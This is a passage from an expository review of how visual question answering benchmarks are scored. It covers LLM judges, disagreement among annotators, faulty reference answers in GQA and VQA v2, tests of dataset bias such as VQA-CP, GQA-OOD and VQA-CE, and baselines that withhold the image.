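3. The judge writes a short explanation and a rating of 1, 2 or 3.
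4. The program converts the rating to 0%, 50% or 100%.

The middle rating, 2, is for incomplete or ambiguous answers. In one worked example, "a few" gets a 2 when the references are numbers of people. In another, "fruit" gets a 1 because the question was what type of fruit the picture shows.

Mañas and colleagues compared LAVE with other methods using the human verdicts on 22,100 answers. These are rank correlations with people:

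| Method | All answers | BLIP-2 on VQA v2 | BLIP-2 on Visual Genome | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA accuracy | 60.1 | 71.5 | 41.2 | 91.4 |
| VQA accuracy with partial credit for similar spelling | 63.9 | 73.2 | 49.9 | 89.6 |
| Sentence similarity | 56.6 | 60.4 | 42.1 | 83.6 |
| LAVE with Flan-T5 | 65.0 | 71.2 | 59.9 | 78.3 |
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 88.4 |

(Visual Genome has one reference per question, so its "VQA accuracy" is exact match.)

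The judge helped most where there was only one reference answer. On VQA v2 its advantage was small, and on yes/no questions string matching agreed better with human judgments. The test did not include GQA, but a judge would probably help more on GQA's open questions than on VQA v2.

These LLM judges are now old, and some of their mistakes were basic. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" as the answer to a question about what a device generally does. Yes/no questions were difficult to judge because 38% of them had both "yes" and "no" among the references. Results also depended on the prompt. Flan-T5's correlation on the development data fell from 66.7 to 59.1 when the prompt had one worked example instead of eight.

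Differences in setup may also explain why ChatGPT did so badly in the test by Ji and colleagues. They removed the exact matches, which are the easiest answers to judge, and their human raters scored similarity to the reference instead of correctness.

Newer judges agree with people more closely. *VISTAQA* (2026) tested them on 250 free-form answers, and GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 93% of them. Exact match marked every answer wrong, so it agreed with people only on the 52% that they also judged wrong. This comparison is fair for models that write freely, but it exaggerates how often exact match rejects correct answers from models prompted to give short answers.

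Leniency remains a problem with model judges. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports that most disagreements between a GPT-5-mini judge and people arose because the judge matched keywords too superficially or was too generous. Four judges from OpenAI and Google correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.82 between GPT-5-mini and people. The judges may share the same faults, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

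### One answer under every method

One of the GQA questions that Luo and colleagues discuss is "Who is holding the bat?" The only reference is "batter". If a model answers "batsman", the methods treat it as follows:

| Method | Treatment of "batsman" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The strings differ | 0% |
| WUPS | WordNet gives both words the same meaning | 100% |
| Alternative answers | "Batsman" is on the list for "batter" | 50–100%, depending on the sentence test |
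| Learned similarity | The scorer compares both answers in the context of the question | Probably high, but not a percentage correct |
| LAVE | The judge should recognise the synonym and give a 3 | 100% |

The last two scores are expected results, because each depends on how a trained model processes the words. VQA accuracy would also be zero if all ten people had written "batter", but 30% if one of them had written "batsman".

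The answer "player" is harder to judge because everyone in a photograph of a baseball game may be a player. It is on the list of alternatives, so it earns at least 50%. A judge could accept it, reject it as too vague or give it the middle rating.

### Why benchmarks still use exact match

Exact match and VQA accuracy need very little computation. LAVE is slower because the judge writes an explanation for every answer, and its best version needed paid access to GPT-3.5. Mañas and colleagues therefore recommend VQA accuracy during model development and LAVE for the final comparison. On VQA v2, however, that comparison has to use the validation split because the test set's reference answers are not public.

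String matching also gives the same score whenever the same script is run on the same answers, whereas an LLM judge may change its verdict. *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a benchmark about hazards in warehouses and other industrial settings, ran its judge three times on 100 questions. The verdicts agreed more than 93% of the time, and the judge agreed with human experts on more than 87% of the questions. The test used a setting that adds some randomness, and turning it off should make verdicts more consistent. But if a company changes or withdraws the model behind a judge, nobody can repeat the old measurement.

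Comparability with older results is another reason to keep the official rule. Ten years of papers report VQA accuracy, and a new model's LAVE score can't be compared with those results unless someone still has the older models' answers and can rescore them. Switching to LAVE also may not change the ranking of models much. On OK-VQA, Mañas and colleagues found the same ranking under both methods, though the scores of BLIP-2 and PromptCap were closer together under LAVE.

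Most of these judges are not given the image. A typical judge prompt, in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), contains the question, the reference and the model's answer, with instructions to accept answers that mean the same as the reference. The text is often enough, because the people who wrote the references had seen the image. When Mañas and colleagues checked 100 answers, they needed the image to judge 12 of them and found it helpful for another 11.

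Those 12 are a serious limitation because they tend to be cases where the references omit a valid answer. In one GQA example from Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, the question is what kind of device is on the table. The reference is "cell phone" and the model answered "laptop". All five people who saw the photograph accepted "laptop", but a judge that compares only the words would probably reject it. Such a judge also cannot detect when a reference is wrong.

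Showing the judge the image may not solve this. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to judge whether a verb described an image. Both were too lenient by human standards, and their verdicts differed considerably. These models are no longer current, but a judge that has to interpret the image can make the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

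The two approaches can be combined. People rarely reject an answer that matches the references well, so a program can accept those answers and send only the rest to a judge, which takes much less work than judging every answer. Ye and colleagues did this in their audit and recommend reporting the result alongside the official score, which keeps results comparable with older papers. However, the corrected score can't be lower than the official one, because the judge never re-examines answers that the program accepted.

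## Ambiguous questions and faulty reference answers

A lenient judge can accept a correct answer that matches none of the references. It is much less useful if a reference is wrong or the question has no single right answer. The scoring program makes no distinction between these three cases:

- **People understand the question differently, or it asks for an opinion.** For "Where are the baby elephants?" in VQA v2, answers include "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad".
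- **People look at different things in the image.** When the question was what is above a cooktop, some wrote "cabinets" and others "hood".
- **The reference is wrong.** One GQA question is whether a door and a logo have the same colour. The reference is "yes", but the door is white and the logo is green.

The elephant and cooktop questions each have several answers that deserve credit. On the door question, the only answer that earns credit is wrong.

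### Why ten people give different answers

*Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) examined 29,921 VizWiz questions and 15,034 VQA v2 questions whose ten answers were not all identical. Five online workers looked at each question with its image and answers, then picked all that applied from a list of nine reasons why answers might differ. A reason counted if at least two workers chose it.

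| Reason | Meaning or example | VizWiz | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question and image allow several readings | 75% | 95% |
| Level of detail | "Plane" and "Boeing" | 72% | 69% |
| Synonyms | "Round" and "circular" | 67% | 65% |
| Answer not in the image | Some people guessed | 34% | 22% |
| Poor image | Blurred, or nothing visible | 24% | 3% |
| Invalid question | There is no proper question | 18% | 15% |
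| Subjectivity | Beauty or fashion sense | 5% | 14% |
| Difficulty | Counting the sheep in a full field | 3% | 12% |
| Spam | A poor answer to a simple question | 1% | 1% |

(Bhattacharya and colleagues state the figures for poor images and difficulty. The others are estimates from the average precision of random guessing on their test questions, which is close to each reason's share but can be about three points off.)

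Careless workers are therefore a minor problem. Ambiguity was a reason for the differing answers to 81.3% of the questions across both datasets. However, the study left out questions on which everyone agreed, and the workers saw the conflicting answers before they judged each question. They also usually chose several reasons at once, so the figure doesn't mean that four in five questions are badly written. Bhattacharya and colleagues give "money", "currency" and "10 dollar bill" as an example of ambiguity, although all three can describe the same banknote.

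They also trained networks to predict the reasons for disagreement. On VQA v2, a network that received only the question had a mean average precision of 43.5%, almost as high as the 44.6% of their full system. A network that received only the image scored 31.9%, barely above the 30.2% for random guessing. Much of the disagreement in VQA v2 is therefore predictable from the question's wording. On VizWiz, the question and the image were equally informative, as expected given its many poor photographs.

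### Do different answers refer to different things?

*VQA Therapy* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2023) studied questions with at least two answers, each given by two or more of the ten people. About 36% of the questions in VQA v2 and VizWiz meet this condition. For each answer, workers outlined the part of the image that supported it. Two outlines counted as the same region if the area they shared was more than 90% of the area they covered together.

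Of the final 5,825 questions, 15.7% had answers that referred to different regions of the image. The share was 22% for VizWiz and 7% for VQA v2. Answers often referred to several regions when the question was about text, but usually to one when it was about colour.

Most of these regions overlapped. Only 99 questions, fewer than 2% of the set, had answers in completely separate parts of the image. Even then the answers could mean the same thing, as with "rsb" and "royal society for blind" on one logo. So when people disagree, they are usually describing the same thing in different words or at a different level of detail.

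The true share of questions whose answers refer to different image regions may be higher, because filtering probably removed some of the most ambiguous questions. Chen and colleagues started with 27,741 questions and dropped an answer if a worker considered it wrong, if it needed no outline or more than one, or if two workers' outlines of it didn't match.

A question can also leave open which object it is about. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset that marks every region a question could refer to. Modern models had difficulty both recognising this ambiguity and finding all the regions.

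### Official answers without a majority

VQA v2 stores the most common of the ten answers to each question as the official one. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calls an official answer disputed if fewer than five people gave it. Of the 214,354 validation questions, 41,201 (19%) have a disputed answer. In a sample of 50,000 questions, the share was 0.2% for yes/no questions, 20% for number questions and 34% for all others.

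Guo then gave the sample to six vision-language models. All six failed to give the official answer on 13.4% of the questions, and 66% of those had a disputed answer. One such question is "What is this man doing?" The official answer is "dissecting worm", which two people wrote. Others wrote "cutting specimen", "science" and "examining", and one of the models answered "Examining specimen".

A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, and the scoring partly explains this result. If only two people gave the official answer, a model can easily fail by giving another reasonable one. But the pattern also held when Guo accepted any answer that at least three people had given, which is closer to VQA accuracy. Of the questions that all six models failed under this rule, 77% were disputed.

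Developers sometimes build a harder benchmark by keeping the questions that current models get wrong. Doing this with VQA v2 would mostly select questions on which people disagree. Checking the questions can prevent this. Sheng and colleagues built a set from questions that fooled a model and had workers remove the invalid ones. By a similar measure, only 10.5% of the remaining questions are disputed.

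### Scores that take disagreement into account

Jolly and colleagues designed MaSSeS to reflect the whole pattern of the ten answers, not just the votes for the system's answer. It has three parts:

1. **Semantic similarity** merges answers whose word embeddings are close, and adds up their votes.
2. **Majority** divides the votes for the system's answer by the votes for the most common answer.
3. **Subjectivity** measures how far people agree, from 0 if all ten answers differ to 1 if all are the same.

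The final score is the majority value times the subjectivity value, both calculated after merging. Jolly and colleagues define subjectivity as a distance between the actual votes and a flat distribution. In all their printed examples, it equals

S = (m − 1) / 9

where m is the number of votes for the most common answer.

In one VizWiz item, five people wrote "ginger peach", two "ginger peach tea", one "ginger peach herbal tea" and two "unanswerable". The system answered "unanswerable", which earns 60% under VQA accuracy. MaSSeS merges the three descriptions into one answer with eight votes. It then multiplies the majority value, 2/8, by the subjectivity value, 7/9, which gives the system 19%. The lower score seems fairer, since eight people could read the label.

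Other results are less convincing. For another item, six people wrote "white" and four wrote some variety of green. The highest possible score is 55%, for "white", so the system loses points because people disagreed. The merging step can also combine answers with different meanings, a weakness of all word embeddings. It combines "yellow" with "orange" in one example, and with a looser similarity threshold it even combines "yes" with "no".

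For the same answers, one system scored 44.8% on VizWiz under VQA accuracy but 22.7% under MaSSeS with the stricter threshold. On VQA v2, its score fell from 51.6% to 41.8%. The larger drop on VizWiz partly reflects how much people disagree there, so MaSSeS is more useful for studying a dataset than for ranking systems.

### Predicting the whole range of answers

Another approach is to treat the ten answers as a distribution that a model should reproduce. Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to possible answers with the confidence people had expressed in them. One of their measures is total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. BEiT-3 was far more accurate than LXMERT (84.2% against 67.1%), but its distance from the human distribution was only slightly smaller (0.436 against 0.448). The two models had slightly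 different validation sets.

The comparison is flawed because it uses people's average confidence in each answer, not the number of people who gave it. An answer from one confident person therefore counts as much as an answer nine people gave with the same average confidence.

In *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2025) multiply VQA accuracy by average confidence. If four people gave the same answer but all marked it "maybe", it scores 50% instead of 100%. They also found that training on the items people were least sure about helped little or did harm.

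Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, go further and adjust a model so that it gives each answer about as often as people do. On the desk item, which has five votes for "laptop" and three for "computer", the adjusted model should say "laptop" half the time. VQA accuracy penalises this. A model that matched the proportions of the ten answers exactly would average 83% on the desk item, while one that always said "laptop" would score 100%.

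Reproducing the distribution makes sense if the minority answers are also valid. If some of them are mistakes, a model that matches the distribution will make those mistakes too.

### A hand-cleaned version of VQA v2

To test whether a model is reliable, one can instead remove doubtful questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) does this for parts of fifteen benchmarks, including VQA v2, and calls the results platinum benchmarks. They are meant to let a perfect model score 100%, so that every error is the model's own.

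For most of the benchmarks, they inspected only the questions that at least one model got wrong, but they relabelled all their VQA v2 questions by hand because they wanted one correct answer per question and the dataset has ten answers for each. They used only yes/no questions, since open questions are more often ambiguous and can have several correct answers. To preserve VQA v2's balance, they sampled the images in pairs and rejected both if either was ambiguous. One rejected question was whether a baby had socks on, which the photograph did not show.

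Of 600 items, 352 (59%) were rejected and 248 were kept. The items were paired, and a clear item was rejected whenever its partner was ambiguous, so the rejection rate is not an error rate. But at least one item in each of the 176 rejected pairs must have had a problem, which means at least 29% of the 600 items did.

This is far more than the 0.2% of yes/no questions that Guo counts as disputed. The two figures are compatible because with only two likely answers, one of them almost always gets at least five votes. A question that splits people six to four is ambiguous but doesn't count as disputed. Vendrow and colleagues may also have been stricter than other people would be.

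Twelve models and settings from January 2025 or earlier made between 6 and 29 errors on the 248 clean questions:

| Model | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November) | 6 | 2.4% |
| o1, medium reasoning | 6 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 2.8% |
| o1, high reasoning | 10 | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 17 | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29 | 11.7% |

These models are now old, but the results show that ambiguity did not cause all of their errors. The set is too small to distinguish between the best models. One model made four more errors with more reasoning than with less, a difference that could easily be chance.

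### How a mistake in a scene graph spreads

In GQA, a mistake about an object in a scene graph can affect every question about that object. Hudson and Manning generated 22.7 million questions from the scene graphs of about 113,000 images, or about 200 questions per image. The balanced version has about 15 per image.

Suppose a graph lists a white door as green. The reference answers to "What color is the door?" and "Is the door white?" will be wrong, and answers to questions that compare the door with something else may be wrong too. Other questions may refer to "the green door", which does not exist.

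A missing object causes different errors. *AGQA* (2021), a similar dataset for video, describes two. A program that relies on an incomplete graph may wrongly indicate that something did not happen, or that a question has one answer when it has several.

Besides questions with several acceptable answers, Luo and colleagues found these problems in their sample of 600 GQA questions:

| Problem | Share | Example |
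|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 6.7% | The white door and the green logo |
| Ambiguous object | 5.8% | A question about "the person in front of the cabinets", where there are two |
| Missing object | 4.3% | "Does the marker look narrow?", with no marker in the image |

The first figure roughly matches the 9 wrong references in 100 that Roger and colleagues found. Luo and colleagues also searched the scene graphs automatically for ambiguous objects, but found them in only 2.9% of training and validation questions. This search misses the ambiguity when the graph leaves out one of the two people, which may explain part of the difference.

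Faulty graphs also affect new tests built from GQA. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) describes a program that changes one element of a GQA question and works out the new answer from the graph. People scored 4 points lower on the changed questions than on the originals. Mismatches between the graph and the image accounted for 3.5 of those points.

VizWiz has no scene graphs, but its labels can also be wrong. In a study by Huh and colleagues, experts answered many questions labelled unanswerable.

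### Why small gaps near the top mean little

Faulty references lower the highest score that a system can earn by being right. If 6.7% of GQA's references are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores about 93%. A system can score higher only by repeating the mistakes:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × g

Here e is the share of questions with a faulty reference, a is the system's accuracy on the other questions, and g is how often it gives the faulty reference answer. The following invented example has faulty references for 10% of the questions:

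| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound questions (a) | 98% | 96% |
| Agreement with faulty references (g) | 10% | 30% |
| Benchmark score | 89.2% | 89.4% |

System B makes twice as many real errors but scores higher. It could have learned to match the faulty reference answers by training on data with the same flaws.

There is some evidence that models earn credit this way. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues counted answers that scored at least 90% but were rejected by at least four of five human graders. When ViLBERT was trained and tested on GQA, the generative version gave 86 such answers and the version that chose from a fixed list of answers gave 128, out of about 10,000 questions. On VQA v2, the figures were 48 and 76. Some examples had faulty reference answers, though the graders could also have been wrong.

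Faulty reference answers matter less for weak systems. If 7% of references are faulty, they can account for at most about a sixth of the errors of a system that scores 60%, but up to 70% of the errors of one that scores 90%. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports a manual check of VQA v2 answers that scored zero and came from systems that could decline to answer. About 93% of these answers really were wrong, and correcting for the rest did not change the ranking of methods for deciding when to decline.

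Correcting the reference answers can change how models rank. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, and removed ambiguous questions. In the part of the test that asks about randomly chosen objects, the number of wrong "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, because the old labels had counted many of them as correct. Ovis2-4B and Ovis2-8B led this part under the new labels, which made its ranking consistent with those of the other two parts.

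## Correct answers reached without the image

A system can answer "red" to the question "What is the color of the fire hydrant?" by examining the image or by guessing. If the reference answer is "red", it scores 100% either way, because the scoring program only compares the answer strings. To find out how much of a score comes from guessing, researchers have withheld the image, replaced it, or changed which answers are common.

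### People who could not see the photograph

Agrawal and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the 2015 VQA photographs. They had three people answer each question without the image, and compared them with people who had a caption or the photograph itself. These are the scores in percent:

| People received | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
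| Question and caption | 57.47 | 78.97 | 39.68 | 44.41 |
| Question and photograph | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

(The caption scores come from a separate set of 3,000 training questions.)

The 67.60% on yes/no questions is better than chance but not impressive, since always answering "yes" scored 70.81% on a different part of the test set. Common sense helped even less on the other questions.

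Networks that had learned patterns in the dataset's answers guessed better than people did without the image. On questions beginning "what sport", people without the image scored 17.86%, while a simple question-only network scored 37.96%. Adding the image raised the network's score to 81.12%. But on questions beginning "how many", the network scored 43.78% without the image and 40.33% with it, so its score on those questions is not evidence that it could count.

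### VQA-CP: different common answers in training and testing

Guessing works because the training and test splits have the same habits. If "tennis" is a common answer in one, it is common in the other. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, broke this link with VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". They made the second version from VQA v2:

1. They merged the training and validation questions.
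2. They grouped questions that had the same first few words and the same answer. For example, all questions beginning "What color is the" with the answer "white" form one group.
3. They put each group entirely in the new training split or entirely in the new test split, while trying to make sure that the training split covered the words in the test.

A system may therefore learn in training that "white" is the usual answer to such questions, then be tested on a set where the usual answer is "black". The training and test photographs are of the same kind, so a system that recognises black objects should still do well.

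The systems of the time did badly. For each column, they trained on the matching training split:

| System | VQA v2 validation | VQA-CP test | VQA-CP, yes/no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | 43.01% | 15.95% | 35.09% |
| 2015 network with image | 51.61% | 19.73% | 34.25% |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 38.35% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 41.01% |

Even MCB, the 2016 challenge winner, did worse than random guessing on yes/no questions. Poor vision alone can't easily explain this, which suggests that the systems were repeating answers that were common in training.

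Hudson and Manning object that VQA-CP penalises systems, "maybe unjustly", for learning what is typical. They consider an educated guess legitimate when there is nothing else to go on. If most plates are white and a photograph is too dark to show a plate's colour, "white" is the sensible answer, but in VQA-CP's test set it can be wrong nearly every time. The objection is weaker when the photograph clearly shows a black plate, but a VQA-CP score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

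The test is also easy to game. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, point out that answers common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. They wrote a program that used only the first few words of each question and picked answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than any published method they compared, but only 0.02% on the rest.

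Teney, Kafle and colleagues also took a normally trained system and barred it from giving its top-ranked answer. Its yes/no score rose from 42.98% to 82.44%. Researchers could exploit the reversal unintentionally, because VQA-CP has no validation split and many chose their settings on the test split. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend looking only at questions in the "other" answer category, and testing the same trained system on data with the original answer patterns.

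### GQA-OOD: rare and frequent answers

A less artificial approach is to leave the training data alone and score rare answers separately. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) does this for GQA with a benchmark called GQA-OOD. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike most of the training data.

They started from GQA's local groups, such as questions about the colour of roses, and kept those with uneven answers. An answer counts as rare if

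n ≤ 1.2 × m

where n is the number of questions with that answer and m is the average number per answer in the group. Suppose a group has 70 questions with the answer "red", 20 with "white", 8 with "yellow" and 2 with "blue". The average is 25 and the limit is 30, so "red" is frequent and the other three are rare. The test-dev version has 1,063 questions with rare answers and 1,733 with frequent ones.

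LXMERT, the best model tested, scored 57.7% on frequent answers and 49.8% on rare ones. A question-only network scored 34.8% and 24.0%. LXMERT's gap of eight points is much smaller than the drops on VQA-CP, but the rare group includes answers up to 1.2 times as common as average. With stricter limits on what counted as rare, the models' scores on the rarest answers fell to about 30 points below their overall accuracy.

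Overall accuracy can hide a reliance on common answers. Kervadec and colleagues trained one version of BottomUp, the design that won the 2017 VQA Challenge, on the balanced GQA data and another on the unbalanced data. The two versions scored 60.7% and 59.8% overall on the validation data, but 45.4% and 41.9% on questions with rare answers.

Three bias-reduction methods developed on VQA-CP lowered the BottomUp model's scores on rare answers. One raised the model's VQA-CP score from 40.1% to 52.0% but lowered its score on rare GQA answers from 42.1% to 32.2%. Success on VQA-CP therefore did not reliably show that a system could handle unusual pictures.

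One model received GQA's own list of the objects in each image instead of having to recognise them, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that the other models fell back on common answers partly because they could not recognise the objects well enough.

### VQA-CE: shortcuts that use the image

A system that uses the image can also take a shortcut. If a question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket, "tennis" is nearly always correct. But one such question in VQA v2 is about the sports field in the background, and the answer is "soccer".

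In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the VQA v2 training data for rules of this kind. An object detector listed the objects in each photograph, and a program looked for combinations of objects and words from the question that often occurred with one answer. It found about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combined words with objects. The tennis rule was correct for 98% of the 667 training items it matched.

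They then divided the validation split into 63,298 counterexamples, for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer, and 147,681 easy items, for which at least one gives the right answer. Another 3,375 items matched no rule. The full test is called VQA-CE, for "counterexamples". These are the scores in percent:

| System | All | Counterexamples | Easy items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 |
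| Question-only baseline | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 |
| BottomUp | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 32.91 | 77.65 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 |

BLOCK scores slightly higher than BottomUp overall, but only because it does better on the easy items.

All three full systems scored about 30 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. Dancette and colleagues conclude that the systems rely on shortcuts, but shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. The counterexamples include fewer yes/no questions and probably more questions on which people disagree, so they would be harder for any system. A human score on the same items would help separate the two causes.

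Individual rules give more direct evidence. One rule answers "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph shows a skateboard. BottomUp and ViLBERT gave that answer to all 31 matching validation items, including the roughly four where it was wrong. The question-only baseline never gave it, so a test that only removes the image would have missed this shortcut.

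### Reading a score against its baseline

Suppose a system scores 80% and a question-only baseline scores 45%. Guessing leaves 55 points to gain, and the system has gained 35 of them, or 64%. In general,

share gained = (s − b) / (100 − b)

where s is the system's score and b is the baseline's. The calculation can change which questions a system seems to be good at. This is MCB on the VQA v2 validation split, using the scores that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues report:

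| Questions | Baseline | MCB | Points gained | Points left by guessing | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.0% | 59.7% | 16.7 | 57.0 | 29% |
| Yes/no | 68.0% | 77.9% | 10.0 | 32.1 | 31% |
| Number | 31.0% | 37.5% | 6.5 | 69.0 | 9% |
| Other | 27.2% | 51.8% | 24.6 | 72.8 | 34% |

MCB achieves about the same share of the available gain over guessing on yes/no questions as on the "other" type, although it seems far better at yes/no questions. On number questions, it barely improves on guessing.

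Among newer models, Qwen3.5-4B scored 80.4% on the same split. This is 36 points above the 44.1% baseline from Dancette and colleagues, or 65% of the 56 points between that baseline and a perfect score.

This doesn't mean that Qwen3.5-4B used the image to answer 65% of the questions. In the example with scores of 80% and 45%, if every answer is either right or wrong, the questions that the system gets right and the baseline gets wrong make up at least 35% of the total. They could make up as much as 55%, if the system also gets wrong 20% of the total that the baseline guessed correctly. Some of the extra correct answers could also come from better guessing or from shortcuts like the skateboard rule.

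The result also depends on the baseline. On the 2015 data, people guessing without the image scored lower than a trained network, so a system's gain would look larger if measured against people. The highest attainable score can also be below 100%. On VQA v2, disagreement between the reference answers limits systems with a fixed answer list to 92.9%. With that limit, the 35 points are 73% of the possible gain over the baseline.

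### Current models without the image

The obvious baseline for a generative model is the same model given only the question, without the image. Most recent tests of this kind use other benchmarks, many of them multiple choice, so their percentages don't apply to VQA v2, GQA or VizWiz.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six general and medical benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy, but this ratio includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 48%, compared with 76% with them. It therefore kept 63% of its accuracy. The questions had four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 45%.

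Results on other benchmarks vary widely. In *MMGist*, a 2026 benchmark study, five recent models averaged 66.7% without the image on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. But in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models scored 40–69% on a set of basic questions with the image and 5–9% without it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* found both patterns within one benchmark, where removing the images barely changed scores on three tasks but lowered scores on others by up to 60 points.

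The answer format explains some of this variation. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks without the images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. This share was 86.2% for yes/no questions and 61.0% for multiple-choice questions. Five random guessers would be expected to reach 69.9% on the multiple-choice questions. These figures imply a share of about 17% for the remaining questions, which are the closest in format to the "other" questions in VQA v2. GPT-5.5, one of the five models, returned nothing for 79% of the questions, so more questions may be guessable than these shares indicate.

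A model's score without the image can also be too low to serve as a baseline. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, found a related effect on 4,500 items from the 2015 VQA data. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, scored 88.29% with the photograph and 72.30% with a written description instead. When they generated a new picture from the description, the score rose to 84.36%. The new picture could not contain more information about the original photograph than the description did. Much of the drop therefore probably came from the absence of any image, which was unfamiliar to the model.

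### Blank, blurred and swapped images

Replacing the image avoids this problem, but the results must be interpreted differently. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten open models 1,000 questions, pairing each question with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an unrelated image. The models treated these images as valid evidence for the question in 45% to 88% of responses, depending on the model. After extra training, this fell to between 3% and 18%, but the models also declined to answer some questions about valid images.

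Answering a question about a missing image is a serious failure for an assistant, because the user gets no warning if a photograph did not upload. But it doesn't show that the model ignores the photographs it does receive. The usual short-answer prompt also limits the answer to a word or phrase and includes no instruction to report a missing image.

Blurring the image shows more directly whether an answer depends on it. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) measured how far the probability of a model's answer fell when the image was completely blurred. For LLaVA-1.5, it fell by less than 30% on a quarter of the items in MMVP, a benchmark of fine visual detail. For Cambrian, it fell by more than 70% on about 90% of items across the benchmarks tested. Most answers depended on the image to some degree.

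### Contradictory answers to related questions

*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) tested whether a model that recognises something in an image still agrees when a question wrongly assumes something else. The test used pairs of images that differ in one element, such as a meadow in one and a bed in the other. One model correctly answered 88.6% of short-answer questions when the wording fitted the image, but only 71.5% of yes/no questions that named something absent.

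The 17-point gap suggests that the model sometimes recognised the right object and then accepted the wrong one. The published averages don't show how often this happened for the same image. GQA's consistency measure is better suited to testing that. The lower score on yes/no questions is more striking because they are easier to guess.

### Overlap with training data

A model may also answer correctly because the test item was in its training data. The risk is greatest where the reference answers are public, as they are for the VQA v2 validation split.

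Overlap between images is a milder problem. VQA v2 and GQA both use COCO photographs, so the training data for one may include photographs from the other's test set, though with different questions. Training on these photographs could help a model recognise the scene without giving it the answer.

Asadi and colleagues found that, on other benchmarks, models tested without images scored higher when the prompt named the dataset. They suggest that the models had learned the datasets' patterns from public training data and from leaked test items. However, a dataset's name can also help a model that has never seen the test items, by indicating the subject or the usual style of answer.

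VQA v2 pairs a question with two similar images that have different answers, so a model can't get both right by remembering the question alone. A model that also remembers the images can still answer both correctly, and testing it without the images would not reveal this.

### Why prior knowledge is not a fault

People also use what they know to interpret what they see. In Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *HumanVQA*, participants answered two-option questions from ten other benchmarks and could look at each image for as long as they liked. They scored 81.0% when they read the question before seeing the image and 75.8% when they read it only afterwards, presumably because reading it first helped them know what to look for.

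A good viewer combines expectation with evidence. In terms of probability,

P(answer | image, question) ∝ P(image | answer, question) × P(answer | question)

The last term is the prior, which a question-only baseline estimates. Suppose 90% of bananas in photographs are yellow and 10% are green. If a photograph is too blurred to favour either colour, "yellow" is still the best answer, at 90%. If a clear photograph is 99 times as likely for a green banana as for a yellow one, the probability of "green" rises to (0.1 × 99) / (0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 1), or about 92%.

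A model that reasons this way would guess well without the image and still change its answer when the image clearly contradicts the guess. A high question-only score therefore shows that the questions are predictable, not that the model ignores the photographs. Giving the same answer with and without the image is also weak evidence that the model ignores it, because the image may simply show a yellow banana. A better test is to replace the yellow banana with a green one and check whether the answer changes.
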